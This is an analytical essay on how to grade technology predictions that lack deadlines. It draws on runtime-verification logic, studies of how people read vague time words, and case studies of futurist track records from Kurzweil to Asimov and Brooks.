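# Assigning deadlines to undated and open-ended technology predictions

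## What an undated prediction leaves open

A technology prediction states that some machine or technique will, or will not, come into use. Grading one means judging it years later against what happened. This is fairly simple when the predictor named both an event and a year. Very often, though, the predictor gave no year and wrote "soon", "within a generation" or "one day", so the grader has to decide what, if anything, would have counted as being wrong.

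In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) argues that pundits have learned to sound daring without committing themselves to anything. They describe a vivid scenario, he says, but leave out its conditions, likelihood and time frame, "so there's no way of assessing accuracy". Forecasting tournaments like those Tetlock studies require competitors to put a probability on a well-defined outcome within a well-defined period.

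Some predictors omit a date honestly. They may be sure that something will happen without knowing when, and then "eventually" is the accurate word. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, set out to score published political forecasts. People who write such forecasts told the researchers that demands for clarity would stop them from expressing what they meant, and that numbers would suggest a precision they did not have. Whether the predictor is evasive or honest, the grader still has to supply the missing date.

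### One claim in five wordings

Suppose somebody predicted in 2000 that household robots would fold laundry. The predicted event is that a robot on general sale folds a basket of mixed dry clothes in an ordinary home, with no person steering it. A grader checks whether this has happened and gives a verdict in December 2026, the *grading date*. We can try the prediction on two fictional histories, one in which no such robot exists by the grading date and another in which the first one goes on sale in 2024.

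| Wording in 2000 | No robot by December 2026 | First robot in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "by 2020" | Failed | Failed, four years late |
| "soon" | Failed on any ordinary reading | Failed, unless "soon" can mean 24 years |
| "within a generation" | Failed if a generation is 20 or 25 years; unresolved if it is 30 | Failed if a generation is 20 years; fulfilled if it is 25 or 30 |
| "eventually" | Unresolved | Fulfilled |
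| "never" | Unresolved | Failed |

Only the prediction that says "by 2020" gives the grader both a horizon and a deadline. The *horizon* is the time between the making of the prediction and the date by which it should come true, here twenty years. The *deadline* is the calendar date on which an unfulfilled prediction counts as failed, here the end of 2020. A prediction made in year *t* with horizon *h* has the deadline *d* = *t* + *h*. It is fulfilled if the event happens by *d* and failed if *d* passes without it. A prediction is *unresolved* if it is neither fulfilled nor failed on the grading date. For a dated prediction, this means that the event has not happened and *d* is still ahead. If the robot first appears in 2024, four years late, the prediction still counts as failed, even though the predictor was right that the robot would come.

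Some graders find that too strict and allow a margin. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a 2013 study in which Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. On a twenty-year horizon that is six years each way, so a forecast for 2020 succeeds if the event comes between 2014 and 2026, and the robot of 2024 counts as a hit instead of a miss. The margin on a five-year forecast is only a year and a half each way, but long forecasts still did worse, with 14 per cent succeeding at eleven years or more, compared with 38 or 39 per cent at shorter ranges. A grader can't calculate this margin without a horizon, and most of the wordings in the table do not give one.

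"Soon" and "within a generation" are *soft-dated claims*, which set a time limit in vague words. The vagueness of "soon" hardly matters here, since few people would stretch the word to 24 years. "Within a generation" is harder to grade because a generation can ordinarily mean twenty, twenty-five or thirty years, which puts the deadline for a prediction made in 2000 at 2020, 2025 or 2030. If the robot arrives in 2024, a grader who reads a generation as twenty years will record a failure, while one who reads it as twenty-five will record a success.

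A prediction that something will happen "eventually" is an *undated claim*, one with no time limit. Its horizon *h* has no value and its deadline *d* never arrives, so a grader can confirm the claim if the event happens but can never declare it refuted. A prediction that something will "never" happen is a *never-claim*. It also has no time limit, so a grader can refute it but never confirm it. One robot in 2024 would refute a never-claim about robots, while twenty-six years without one would leave it unproved.

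Predictors can save others this work by dating their predictions themselves. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of predictions with three labels: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, and "not in my lifetime". He defined the last as not before 2050, when he will have just turned 95. In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that 19 were still open, including five labeled "not in my lifetime".

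Brooks also marked several predictions before their deadlines. One was that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent, and he marked himself right with five months to go. The claim was strictly still unresolved, but the outcome was hardly in doubt. He did the same, eighteen months ahead, for a claim that driverless taxis would not serve fifty of the biggest US cities before 2028. That decision is riskier because it depends on a second forecast, about how fast the taxi company Waymo can expand.

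### The event and its date

Laundry robots would make a poor test of a deadline, because people could argue for years about when they arrived. The start-up Weave Robotics launched a stationary laundry-folding machine in February 2026 and opened preorders in July for a wheeled home robot at $7,999, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) reports that humanoid models from LG and Weave were on sale by December, but still for early adopters. Another home robot, Neo, attempts the laundry while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely.

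The most impressive performance in DeGeurin's account took place in an industrial laundry, not a home. A machine from the French company Gobano Robotics folded white towels there for 18 hours, with a success rate of 99.5 per cent and 68 per cent of a human worker's throughput. A generous grader might say that the events in the account fulfilled the prediction "household robots will fold laundry" in February 2026, while a strict one might say it has not happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a table of AI milestones with forecast dates, uses a harder wording, in which the robot must fold laundry "as well as the best humans". The table gives a forecast date of mid-2021 and marks the milestone as missed. Gobano's machine would not meet it either, because it was slower than an ordinary worker.

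Vagueness about the event is easy to mistake for vagueness about time. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's attempt to learn from old forecasts, includes a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The dates are clear, but access for thousands of people, for millions and for billions came in different decades, so whether the prediction came true depends on what "wide" means. By contrast, anyone with the measurements can settle a 1972 forecast from the same collection, that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

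Adding a date does not make a vaguely described event clear. Lehner and colleagues drew 237 forecast events from fourteen political and intelligence documents and gave their raters a period for each. The raters' judgements yielded a true-or-false verdict for 187 events but not for the other 50. One of those 50 was that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq between January 2007 and July 2009. One rater answered that this had happened and the other that it had not.

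From here on, this report assumes that the predictor and grader agree on what would count as the event happening, and that only the timing is in question. Most real predictions are less clear than this, but without the assumption we couldn't tell whether two graders disagree because they chose different deadlines or because they interpreted the event differently.

### What a grader can do with a missing date

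The grader can leave the claim open, recording it as unresolved until the event happens. The grader can also exclude it, so that it counts neither for nor against the predictor, or supply a deadline. The deadline can come from the predictor's words, from the context in which they were written, or from a fixed rule that gives every undated claim the same number of years.

An *imputed deadline* is one that the grader supplies because the predictor gave none. It makes every claim in the laundry example gradable, but the grade can depend on the deadline the grader chooses. The "eventually" claim fails if the grader allows twenty years, because the robot of 2024 arrives too late, but succeeds if the grader allows twenty-five. A "never" claim counts as correct if the deadline passes and nothing has happened. A grader who allows twenty years would therefore have to mark "robots will never fold laundry"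 as correct in 2026, despite the robot of 2024.

In practice, graders supply deadlines. Some of the documents that Lehner and colleagues scored had no clear forecast period, so the researchers specified one. They also quote a sentence from the private intelligence company Stratfor's 2006 forecast for Iran, which said the nuclear crisis would likely end with Tehran "eventually backing down". The forecast was for a single year, so a reader could take the deadline from its title and close the question at the end of 2006, or take "eventually" literally and leave the question open.

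In the same paper, Lehner and colleagues expected hindsight to distort how forecasters remembered their own vague words. A forecaster who wrote "fair chance" would remember having meant a low probability if the event failed to happen and a high one if it did. Words about time seem just as vulnerable. A grader who already knows that the robot came in 2024 may well decide that "a generation" meant twenty-five years all along. The researchers partly addressed the problem by dividing the work between two groups. One group read the documents and inferred how likely each event was supposed to be. The other checked what had happened without seeing the documents or knowing whether the forecasters had expected the event, so it could not tilt its verdicts to suit them.

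### Why people care about the score

Readers use past accuracy to decide whom to believe, but measured accuracy depends partly on how the scorer treats timing. Supporters of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil often credit him with 86 per cent accuracy. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reached that figure by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and adding 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78 per cent. The blogger Dan Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and found 7 per cent accuracy. A year or two of leeway cannot explain that gap, most of which presumably comes from how generously each man interpreted the events.

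Excluding vague predictions can also leave accurate forecasters out of a ranking, as Luu's own scorecard shows. He judged the overall vision of Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and the old Microsoft leadership to be uncannily accurate, but gave their predictions no percentage because the time frames were too vague to score. The economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly takes the conservative side of other people's rash bets, has 100 per cent. Caplan therefore tops a list of percentages that omits Gates.

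Such tables also matter to arguments about artificial intelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen has responded to arguments that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. To find out, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the firm Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers. As Karnofsky reports in *the track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. He concluded that even this record would be good enough to take the claim about the century seriously. If enough of the predictions lack dates, the rule for grading undated predictions could create or erase a fifteen-point difference between writers.

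Scoring old predictions may soon take little work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models extract Asimov's predictions from an old newspaper article and score them. Ten of the predictions matched ones on Arb's list, and seven of those received the same scores Arb had given. If this approach spreads, a single rule for handling "eventually" could determine the track records of many dead authors.

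Others have cited past predictions as a reason for doubt. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found the experts' dates indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of predictions that had already failed. Their collection includes only dated predictions, so it omits anyone who wrote only that machines would think "one day". Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that AI has gone through repeated periods of hype, and asked whether people should adjust their current expectations to account for that history.

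They look so far back because little in the current forecasts can be graded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its estimates of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Near-term claims with dates are easier to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project checked the 2025 predictions from its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and compared the $18 billion it had expected for OpenAI's annualized revenue with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

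Much of the credit people give for predictions goes to ones that had no deadline. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes acquaintances who staked their careers on AI becoming "a huge, huge deal". He thought it was a bad bet at the time and now thinks it succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. He is probably right to give them credit, but the prediction as worded has no deadline. If the field had stalled, he could have kept calling it a bad bet and they could have kept waiting, because no date had been set for settling the question.

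## Leaving undated claims unresolved, or leaving them out

A grader who wants to add nothing to an undated claim can leave it open until the event happens, but the claim can then only be resolved as true. The philosopher Karl Popper explained why in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. Popper called a statement strictly existential if it asserts that something exists without limiting where or when. "There is a white raven" is an example. Finding one white raven would prove it, but nobody can disprove it, because that would require searching the whole of space and time. For the same reason, nobody can prove its denial, "there are no white ravens", though a single white raven would refute it. Popper compared the laws of nature to prohibitions of this kind. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to a ban on perpetual-motion machines,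 and one working machine would refute it.

"Robots will eventually fold laundry" is existential in the same way, since it claims that a robot will do so in some future year. "Robots will never fold laundry" denies this. One of the two must be true, but the grader has to leave both open until such a robot exists.

Popper was writing about isolated statements, and he allowed that an existential statement can make a larger theory easier to test. Predictors sometimes supply that larger theory. For example, someone who writes that robots will fold laundry once computers are a thousand times faster, and that computers double in speed every two years, has in effect predicted laundry-folding robots in about twenty years. The word "eventually" alone gives no basis for calculating a date.

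### What a finite record can settle

Computer scientists had the same problem checking programs meant to run indefinitely. An engineer can observe only what a web server has done so far, but its requirements cover everything it will ever do. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Their follow-up, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), contrasts these with safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" does not happen. If a server has kept a user waiting for an hour, it has not violated the requirement that "every user eventually gets an answer", because the answer may still come. But showing one customer's bank balance to another violates a safety property, and nothing the server does later can undo the violation.

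A claim that a technology will eventually exist is a liveness property, and a claim that it will never exist is a safety property. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and here the "bad thing" is the invention, even if people would welcome it.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so it holds exactly when both of them hold. This helps with predictions that give an earliest date but no deadline. Suppose somebody wrote in 2000 that robots would fold laundry one day, but not before 2020. A laundry-folding robot in 2015 would refute "not before 2020", and therefore the whole prediction. If there is still no such robot in December 2026, the grader can mark "not before 2020" as correct but has to leave "one day" open.

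Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, turned this kind of reasoning into a rule for giving verdicts. Runtime verification means checking a system while it runs, and LTL is a logic for statements about time. Let *u* be the finite record so far, and let φ be a requirement on the whole infinite future. The verdict on φ is then:

- true, if every possible continuation of *u* satisfies φ;
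- false, if no possible continuation of *u* satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy φ and others do not.

An automatic monitor for "eventually *p*" outputs "inconclusive" until *p* first happens, then switches to "true". It can never output "false", because *p* might still happen later. A monitor for "always *p*" can reach "false" but not "true". The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a verdict of "true" or "false" is permanent. An observer checking an "eventually" requirement can therefore stop as soon as the required state occurs, as *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) points out.

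The rule covers every possible continuation, even absurdly unlikely ones, so Brooks would have had to wait until the last day to mark his claim about electric cars. That is pedantic in his case, but it keeps the grader's own forecasts out of the verdict.

Adding a time limit removes the asymmetry. Suppose the grader checks once a year. Let *p* mean "a laundry-folding robot is on sale this year", and let X mean "next year", so that XX*p* is about the year after next. "Eventually *p*, within *k* years" is then a finite list of alternatives:

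*p* or X*p* or XX*p* or … or X<sup>*k*</sup>*p*

Each alternative is about a single year, which the grader can check when it comes. The claim is true from the first year in which an alternative holds, and false if none has held by the end of year *k*, so it can't be "inconclusive" after that. Without the limit, the list never ends and there is always another year to wait for. The encyclopedia article *Safety and liveness properties* explains that an answer within a fixed time counts as a safety property for this reason, since a missed time limit is a bad event that an observer can see. The logic works for any finite *k*, although a limit of a thousand years is too long to be useful to anyone alive today.

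The limit doesn't have to be a date. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must finish its initialisation before it starts any parallel tasks. The verdict is true if the initialisation finishes first and false if a task starts first. Predictions about the order of inventions work the same way. Someone who predicted in 1970 that a computer would beat the world chess champion before one beat a top Go player gave no year, but the prediction could have failed. It came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. A grader who discards every prediction without a calendar year will lose some good ones like this.

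Other claims can never be confirmed or refuted, however long we wait. The standard example in computing is "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement". An unanswered request may still be acknowledged later, and even if every request so far has been acknowledged, the next one may not be. The familiar economic prediction that a new job will eventually appear for every job machines destroy has the same structure. Bauer and colleagues tested their method on 97 specifications from a public collection, and for more than forty of them the monitor could only ever output "inconclusive".

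Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) had already tried to make such results more useful in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, where they argue that a logic with only two verdicts has to judge some cases prematurely. They keep "true" and "false" for settled cases and divide the rest into "presumably true" and "presumably false", roughly according to how things would stand if the record stopped now. An unfulfilled "eventually" claim is then presumably false, and a "never" claim that hasn't yet been contradicted is presumably true. This doesn't help much with technology predictions, because an unfulfilled "eventually" claim would get the same verdict a day after it was made as a century later, although a century without fulfilment is surely stronger evidence against it.

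### A hundred claims, thirty fulfilled

Suppose an author made 100 undated claims twenty years ago, each saying that something would "eventually" happen, and 30 have come true. A grader who counts only closed claims gets 30 out of 30, or 100 per cent. This figure doesn't measure foresight, because these claims can close only by coming true, so the author would also score 100 per cent with one fulfilled claim or with ninety-nine. A grader who counts the open claims as failures gets 30 per cent. A grader who reports "30 fulfilled, 70 open" describes the record correctly but has no accuracy figure.

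The invented numbers below show what happens as the same 100 claims get older.

| Years since the claims | Fulfilled | Open | Score on closed claims only | Score with open claims as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | None | 0% |
| 5 | 8 | 92 | 100% | 8% |
| 20 | 30 | 70 | 100% | 30% |
| 40 | 48 | 52 | 100% | 48% |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60% |

Suppose the sixty claims fulfilled by year 80 are the only ones that will ever come true. The score on closed claims is then forty points too high from the first success onwards, however long the grader waits. The score that counts open claims as failures starts too low and rises to the correct value, but the grader has to keep reversing verdicts along the way. Eighteen claims counted as failures at year 20 have become successes by year 40, so those failure verdicts were never definite in the sense used in runtime verification.

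The count of 30 fulfilled and 70 open means that between 30 and 100 per cent of the claims will eventually come true. By year 80 the minimum has risen to 60 per cent, but the maximum is still 100 because the passage of time can't rule out the remaining forty.

A sceptic who said "never" to the same 100 inventions would instead score 0 per cent on closed claims from the first success onward. If open claims counted as correct, the sceptic would score 70 per cent at year 20 and 40 per cent at year 80. Counting only closed claims, the enthusiast therefore beats the sceptic by 100 per cent to 0 at year 20, even though 70 of their 100 disagreements are still undecided.

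Age also distorts comparisons between authors. If two people make equally good claims sixty years apart, the earlier author scores 60 per cent in the table and the later one 30 per cent on the same grading date. A fair comparison must use the same waiting time for both, which is the idea behind a fulfilment curve.

The bias is harder to spot in a real collection, where failed dated claims keep the score below an implausible 100 per cent. Suppose the author of the 100 undated claims also made 20 dated ones, whose deadlines have all passed, and got 8 right. The score on the dated claims is 40 per cent. Adding only the 30 undated claims that came true raises it to 38 out of 50, or 76 per cent, which is good but believable. Adding all the undated claims, with the open ones as failures, gives 38 out of 120, or 32 per cent.

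### Is "unresolved" fair?

The argument for marking an undated claim "unresolved" is that it adds nothing to what the predictor said. If the prediction was only that something would happen "eventually", a grader who marks it false after twenty years is judging a claim the predictor never made. Bauer and colleagues make a related point about software. An engineer needs to know whether a requirement really holds or could still be violated, and a report of "no failure so far" does not distinguish between the two.

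The reply is that marking undated claims as unresolved rewards predictors for leaving out the date. In the earlier example, 8 of the 20 dated claims came true on time, which gives the author 8 successes and 12 failures. If another 5 came true late, the same claims made without dates would give 13 successes, 7 open claims and no failures. The author's record would look better even though readers would have learned less about the future.

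A predictor can ask for this treatment in advance. In the introduction to *Future Shock* (1970), the futurist Alvin Toffler told readers to take all his dates "with a grain of judgment" and to read every "will" as though "probably" came before it. A grader who followed those instructions would find it hard to mark any of his predictions wrong.

The reply seems right about scores but not about single claims. If somebody said something would happen "eventually" and it has not happened yet, "unresolved" is the correct description. If it does happen, the claim should not earn a point, at least not in the same total as claims that could have failed, because it could never have been marked wrong. A grader who accepts this has a good reason to leave undated claims out of the total altogether.

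### Leaving claims out

Excluding claims works only if the grader chooses them by their wording, before looking at the outcomes. A rule against undated wording removes all hundred claims and leaves nothing to score. A grader who drops only the claims that are still open keeps the thirty successes and again gets a score of 100 per cent. Graders can easily do this by accident, because a vague claim looks like a prediction if it has come true and like padding if it hasn't.

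A strict rule can also leave very little to grade. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports Arb Research's work on Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Leech notes that almost none of the three writers' predictions took the form "By Year X technology Y will pass on metric Z". Arb kept most of the undated predictions by assigning them a time horizon. But Karnofsky, in *the track record of futurists seems fine*, also gives results for a much stricter subset, limited to predictions that had a definite date, were about what technology could do, and scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for difficulty.

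| Author | Predictions in the main set | Share right | Predictions in the strict subset | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 66 | 44% | 10 | 83% |
| Clarke | 325 | 47% | 13 | 55% |
| Heinlein | 67 | 32% | 2 | 0% |

The strict subset keeps 25 of 458 predictions. Asimov goes from slightly behind Clarke to far ahead, but his 83 per cent is based on only six predictions, five right and one wrong, after ambiguous cases are excluded. If one of those five had been wrong, he would have scored 67 per cent. Heinlein's zero comes from a single wrong prediction. These changes can't be attributed to dates alone, because the subset also leaves out easy predictions and those about economics or culture. Asimov already scored 73 per cent on technology predictions of every difficulty, with or without dates.

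The percentages also exclude a category that Arb used for both ambiguous cases and near misses, because Karnofsky divided the correct predictions by the total of correct and incorrect ones. Luu objected that a near miss is still a miss. If everything in that category counted as not right, the main-set scores would be 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 for Clarke and 28 for Heinlein. That probably overcorrects, since some of these predictions were ambiguous, but it cuts Asimov's lead over Heinlein from about thirteen points to about six.

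Luu's own scorecard shows how hard it is to exclude undated claims consistently. He gave the Microsoft leadership no percentage, but he gave one to Buckminster Fuller, the designer who popularised the geodesic dome. Luu listed Fuller's predictions from one interview, including that we would send people by radio, put people on the moon for a year, and automate humans out of physical work entirely. None of the listed predictions has a date. Luu said there were too few to rate Fuller properly, but still reported 0 per cent accuracy for the ones he had found.

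Under the three-valued rule, the claims about radio, the moon and work are all inconclusive. Luu gave Fuller a percentage and Microsoft none, but a consistent standard would give either both of them a percentage, probably a high one for Microsoft, or neither. Luu could fairly defend his treatment of the radio claim, because Fuller's reason for it was that atoms and radio waves both have frequencies, which will never be a good argument. But this is a judgement that the event is impossible, which is different from finding that its time has run out. It also doesn't apply to the end of physical work, which could still happen.

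For other authors, Luu took a date from the context. Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) is about the "third millennium", which runs to the year 3000. Luu tried to include only the predictions that seemed to be about 2022 or earlier, but acknowledged that Dixon's vagueness made it hard to get this right every time. He judged 8 of Dixon's 79 predictions to be right. Jacque Fresco's *Looking Forward* (1969) describes life in the twenty-first century. Luu accepted that most of its predictions were technically too early to judge, but he saw nothing accurate among those that could be judged.

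Luu explains many of his decisions. He graded predictions as they were written, and left out statements that something "may" happen because they are true whether it happens or not. He also skipped some predictions that an existing trend would continue. But he gives no general rule for a missing date, so the treatment varies from author to author. His handling of Kurzweil is a better model because readers can see exactly which decision changes the score. Luu counted 4 correct predictions out of 59, then added that a reader could include three more arguable cases and make it 7 out of 62, which raises the score from 7 to 11 per cent.

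### Asking for the date first

Forecasting sites avoid most of this by refusing undated claims at the start. Long Bets, a site for public wagers run by the Long Now Foundation, requires an end date at least two years away. On Metaculus, where thousands of people forecast the same questions, someone who wants to ask whether robots will fold laundry has to add a deadline, such as 2030, and define what counts as a yes. Metaculus also has questions about when something will happen. Forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates and can often put some of it after the last date on the scale. Someone who is sure that the robot will arrive but unsure when can express this in their forecast, and will lose points if it arrives much sooner than the forecast implied.

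Brooks made a similar commitment without using a site. In *predictions scorecard*, he promised to leave his original predictions unedited, including typing errors, and to review them every year for 32 years if he lasted that long. He highlights each date as it arrives, so nobody has to decide later which of his claims are old enough to judge. Asimov and Fuller left no instructions for scoring their predictions, so anyone who wants to score them has to find the dates in what they wrote.

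## Turning time words into dates

To grade a prediction that something will happen "soon", someone has to replace the word with a number of years. The natural source for that number is how people ordinarily use the word. Psychologists and linguists have measured this for many time expressions, but their studies cover everyday events, more like brushing one's teeth than inventing a machine.

### "Recently" and "soon"

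Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, studied the expressions "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". Their data came from a survey they had run for a study published in 2024, in which native English speakers read how long ago an event had happened and rated how well a sentence described it. For example, they read that Tom's birthday was one day ago and rated the statement "Tom had his birthday recently". The survey covered six events, each at seven distances in the past, and a hundred people rated each event with all four expressions. The researchers rescaled the resulting 16,800 ratings to run from 0 to 1.

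Somebody who says "I just brushed my teeth" means minutes ago, while "I just celebrated my birthday" can mean days ago. The model handles this by separating the event from the adverb. Its first step converts the elapsed time *t* into a number *x* that depends only on the event:

*x* = ½ [1 + erf(*t* / (*σ*<sub>e</sub>√2))]

Here *σ*<sub>e</sub> is a time scale belonging to the event, and erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. The value of *x* is 0.5 at the moment of the event and climbs towards 1 as *t* becomes large compared with *σ*<sub>e</sub>. The second step turns *x* into a predicted rating, using two numbers that depend only on the adverb:

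rating = exp[−½ ((*x* − *μ*<sub>a</sub>) / *σ*<sub>a</sub>)²]

This is a bell curve with its peak at *μ*<sub>a</sub> and a width of *σ*<sub>a</sub>. The best fit for "recently" had a peak at 0.45 and a width of 0.09. We can use these values to calculate when "recently" stops being a good description, taking a predicted rating of 0.5 as the cut-off. The results are rough because the parameters are rounded.

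| Event | Time scale *σ*<sub>e</sub> | "Recently" falls to 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 16 hours | 2 hours |
| Birthday | 7 months | 1 month |
| Vacation | 9 months | 5 or 6 weeks |
| Sabbatical | 1.5 years | 11 weeks |
| Year abroad | 2.4 years | 4 months |
| Marriage | 4.4 years | 7 or 8 months |

In this model, "recently" reaches about 2,500 times as far back for a marriage as for brushing teeth, although the adverb's two numbers are the same for both. The researchers compared the model with a simpler approach that fits a separate bell curve to each of the 24 pairs of event and adverb. Both had an average error of 0.20, but the model uses only ten curves. The researchers compared each prediction with every individual rating, so some of that error comes from disagreement between people, which no single curve could remove. The model did worst on "some time ago", with an average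 error of 0.28.

None of this is about the future, and it may not apply to "soon", because a speaker usually knows when a past event happened but is often guessing about a future one. An older study, Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder's *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* (1985), did include "soon". In its two experiments, people put numbers on vague time words in sentences about everyday acts, and they gave longer estimates for rare acts and for acts that take a long time.

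An invention happens once, and people may work on it for decades. If the pattern extends to inventions, "soon" should allow more time for a thinking machine than for a dinner guest's arrival, and several years seems a fair reading. This is an extrapolation, since neither group of researchers asked about inventions, and the biggest event that Kenneweg and colleagues included was a marriage.

The closest evidence on "in the near future" is about the word "future" on its own. In *Cognitive representations of the future*, Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) asked 572 people in 24 countries what point in time the word brought to mind. The average answer was 15 years ahead and the median was 10. In *Does episodic future thinking differ when considering the future*, Milfont, Cuttance-Dunne and Ellis asked 212 American adults in 2024 about their thoughts of the future on a typical day and got much shorter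 answers, typically between one and five years ahead. Those asked to think about the future of the natural environment were more likely to look ten or more years ahead, so here too the subject changes the time scale. If "the future" is about ten years away or less, a grader who gives "the near future" more than ten years is generous.

Even for one person, a time word may not correspond to a consistent number of years. Medical Xpress (2018) reports research from the University of Toronto in which people's sense that an event was "soon" or "far away" did not change consistently with their estimates in days or months. A predictor could presumably add five years to an estimate and still call the event close.

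### Whether to give the word a number

Linguists who label text for computers often decline to put a number on vague time words. May, Zaczynska and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction and Normalization of Vague Time Expressions in German*, found that almost 30 per cent of the time expressions in their collection of news articles were vague. The usual labelling standard records many of these only as references to the past or the future. The researchers proposed a more informative notation that uses X for an unknown digit, so that "in a few days" means between one and nine days from now and "decades ago" means a two-digit number of years. This doesn't work for "soon", which doesn't imply a unit. Under the labelling guidelines in *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025), annotators must leave the amount blank for "a few", "several" and "many", and must not "quantify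 inherently vague expressions with specific numbers".

Leaving the number blank is sensible in a database, where it does no harm, but a grader who does so has no deadline and must go back to marking the claim "unresolved".

One alternative is to ask people how long a time expression lasts. In *An open dataset of Chinese duration expressions*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) had 55 participants do this for various Chinese expressions, choosing a unit from seconds to years and then typing an amount. After dropping participants who failed simple checks, the researchers published the average, median and spread for each of 84 expressions. A grader could look up a word in such a list and get a deadline. However, the participants saw each expression outside a sentence, and the work on "recently" suggests that a single number per word will be badly wrong for many events.

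Another approach is to learn what a time expression means from when the events it referred to took place. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) did this with tweets about 60 Dutch football matches. For each time expression, the system measured the gap between tweet and kick-off in 59 matches and used the typical gap to estimate the start of the remaining one. Medians worked better than means. Tweets with the phrase for "less than an hour to go" came a median of 53 minutes before kick-off but a mean of 21 hours before, presumably because a few referred to something else. People also tended to be vaguer when the match was further away, writing "next week" instead of giving the day and hour.

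It would be a mistake for a grader to treat old technology predictions in the same way, by collecting everything that anyone said would come "soon" and measuring the waits. Every football match in the collection took place, but some inventions never arrive, and those have no wait to measure. A grader who used this method would also excuse predictors for being wrong. If the things people called "soon" have typically taken thirty years, "soon" would mean thirty years, and half of the predictions that eventually came true would count as on time.

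Some speakers also choose vague words for reasons that have little to do with what they expect. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Only timeline will tell* describes a study of 2,130 press releases from 14 industries in which two firms held most of the market. The researchers searched the releases for dates, time frames such as "two months" and looser terms such as "quickly". They found that companies used vague or distant timing to deter rivals from responding. If a company says "in the coming years" to keep a competitor guessing, surveys of ordinary usage will not show what date its managers had in mind.

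Language models could apply a reading of "soon" to thousands of predictions, but somebody would still have to decide which readings are right. In *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), four models answered 3,300 questions about household events, and all did worst on vague time words. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now well out of date, but the need for an answer key remains. To mark the vague questions, the researchers had to survey people about how well each word fitted each event, and a grader of technology predictions has no such survey to use.

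### Generations, centuries and thousands of days

"Within a generation" at least refers to a length of time. If a generation is the time between a parent's birth and a child's, it is now around thirty years in most rich countries, and was shorter where people had children younger. Writers who use the word for an age group, such as millennials, usually mean fifteen to twenty years. Twenty-five years is a common compromise. The Greek historian Herodotus counted three generations to a century, or about 33 years each.

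"Within a generation" is usually read as within 20, 25 or 30 years. All three readings give the same verdict if the event happens in the first 20 years or has still not happened after 30. For the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who used the phrase in 1967, the verdict depends on the reading only if the event came between 1987 and 1997. Twenty-five years is a reasonable choice because it is within five years of the other two, but a grader who wants a verdict of "failed" to withstand objections should wait the full 30.

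"This century" sets a clear deadline, but the time left until then depends on when the predictor was writing. It was fifty years in 1950, ten in 1990 and a hundred at the start of 2001. Predictions made in identical words eleven years apart could therefore differ greatly in difficulty. A few writers probably mean "in the next hundred years", so the deadline is most certain when the predictor adds the date. Karnofsky did this in a 2021 passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He gave a two-thirds chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive "this century (by 2100)".

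"In the foreseeable future" is the hardest of these phrases to turn into a date, because how far anyone can foresee depends on the subject. Accountants who judge whether a company can carry on for the foreseeable future often look about a year ahead. The US Fish and Wildlife Service used 45 years when it listed the polar bear as a threatened species in 2008. For technology, one possible figure is around 15 to 20 years, the point at which respondents in a study by Tonn and colleagues said their ability to imagine the future went "dark". The study was not about this phrase, so the figure is only a rough guide.

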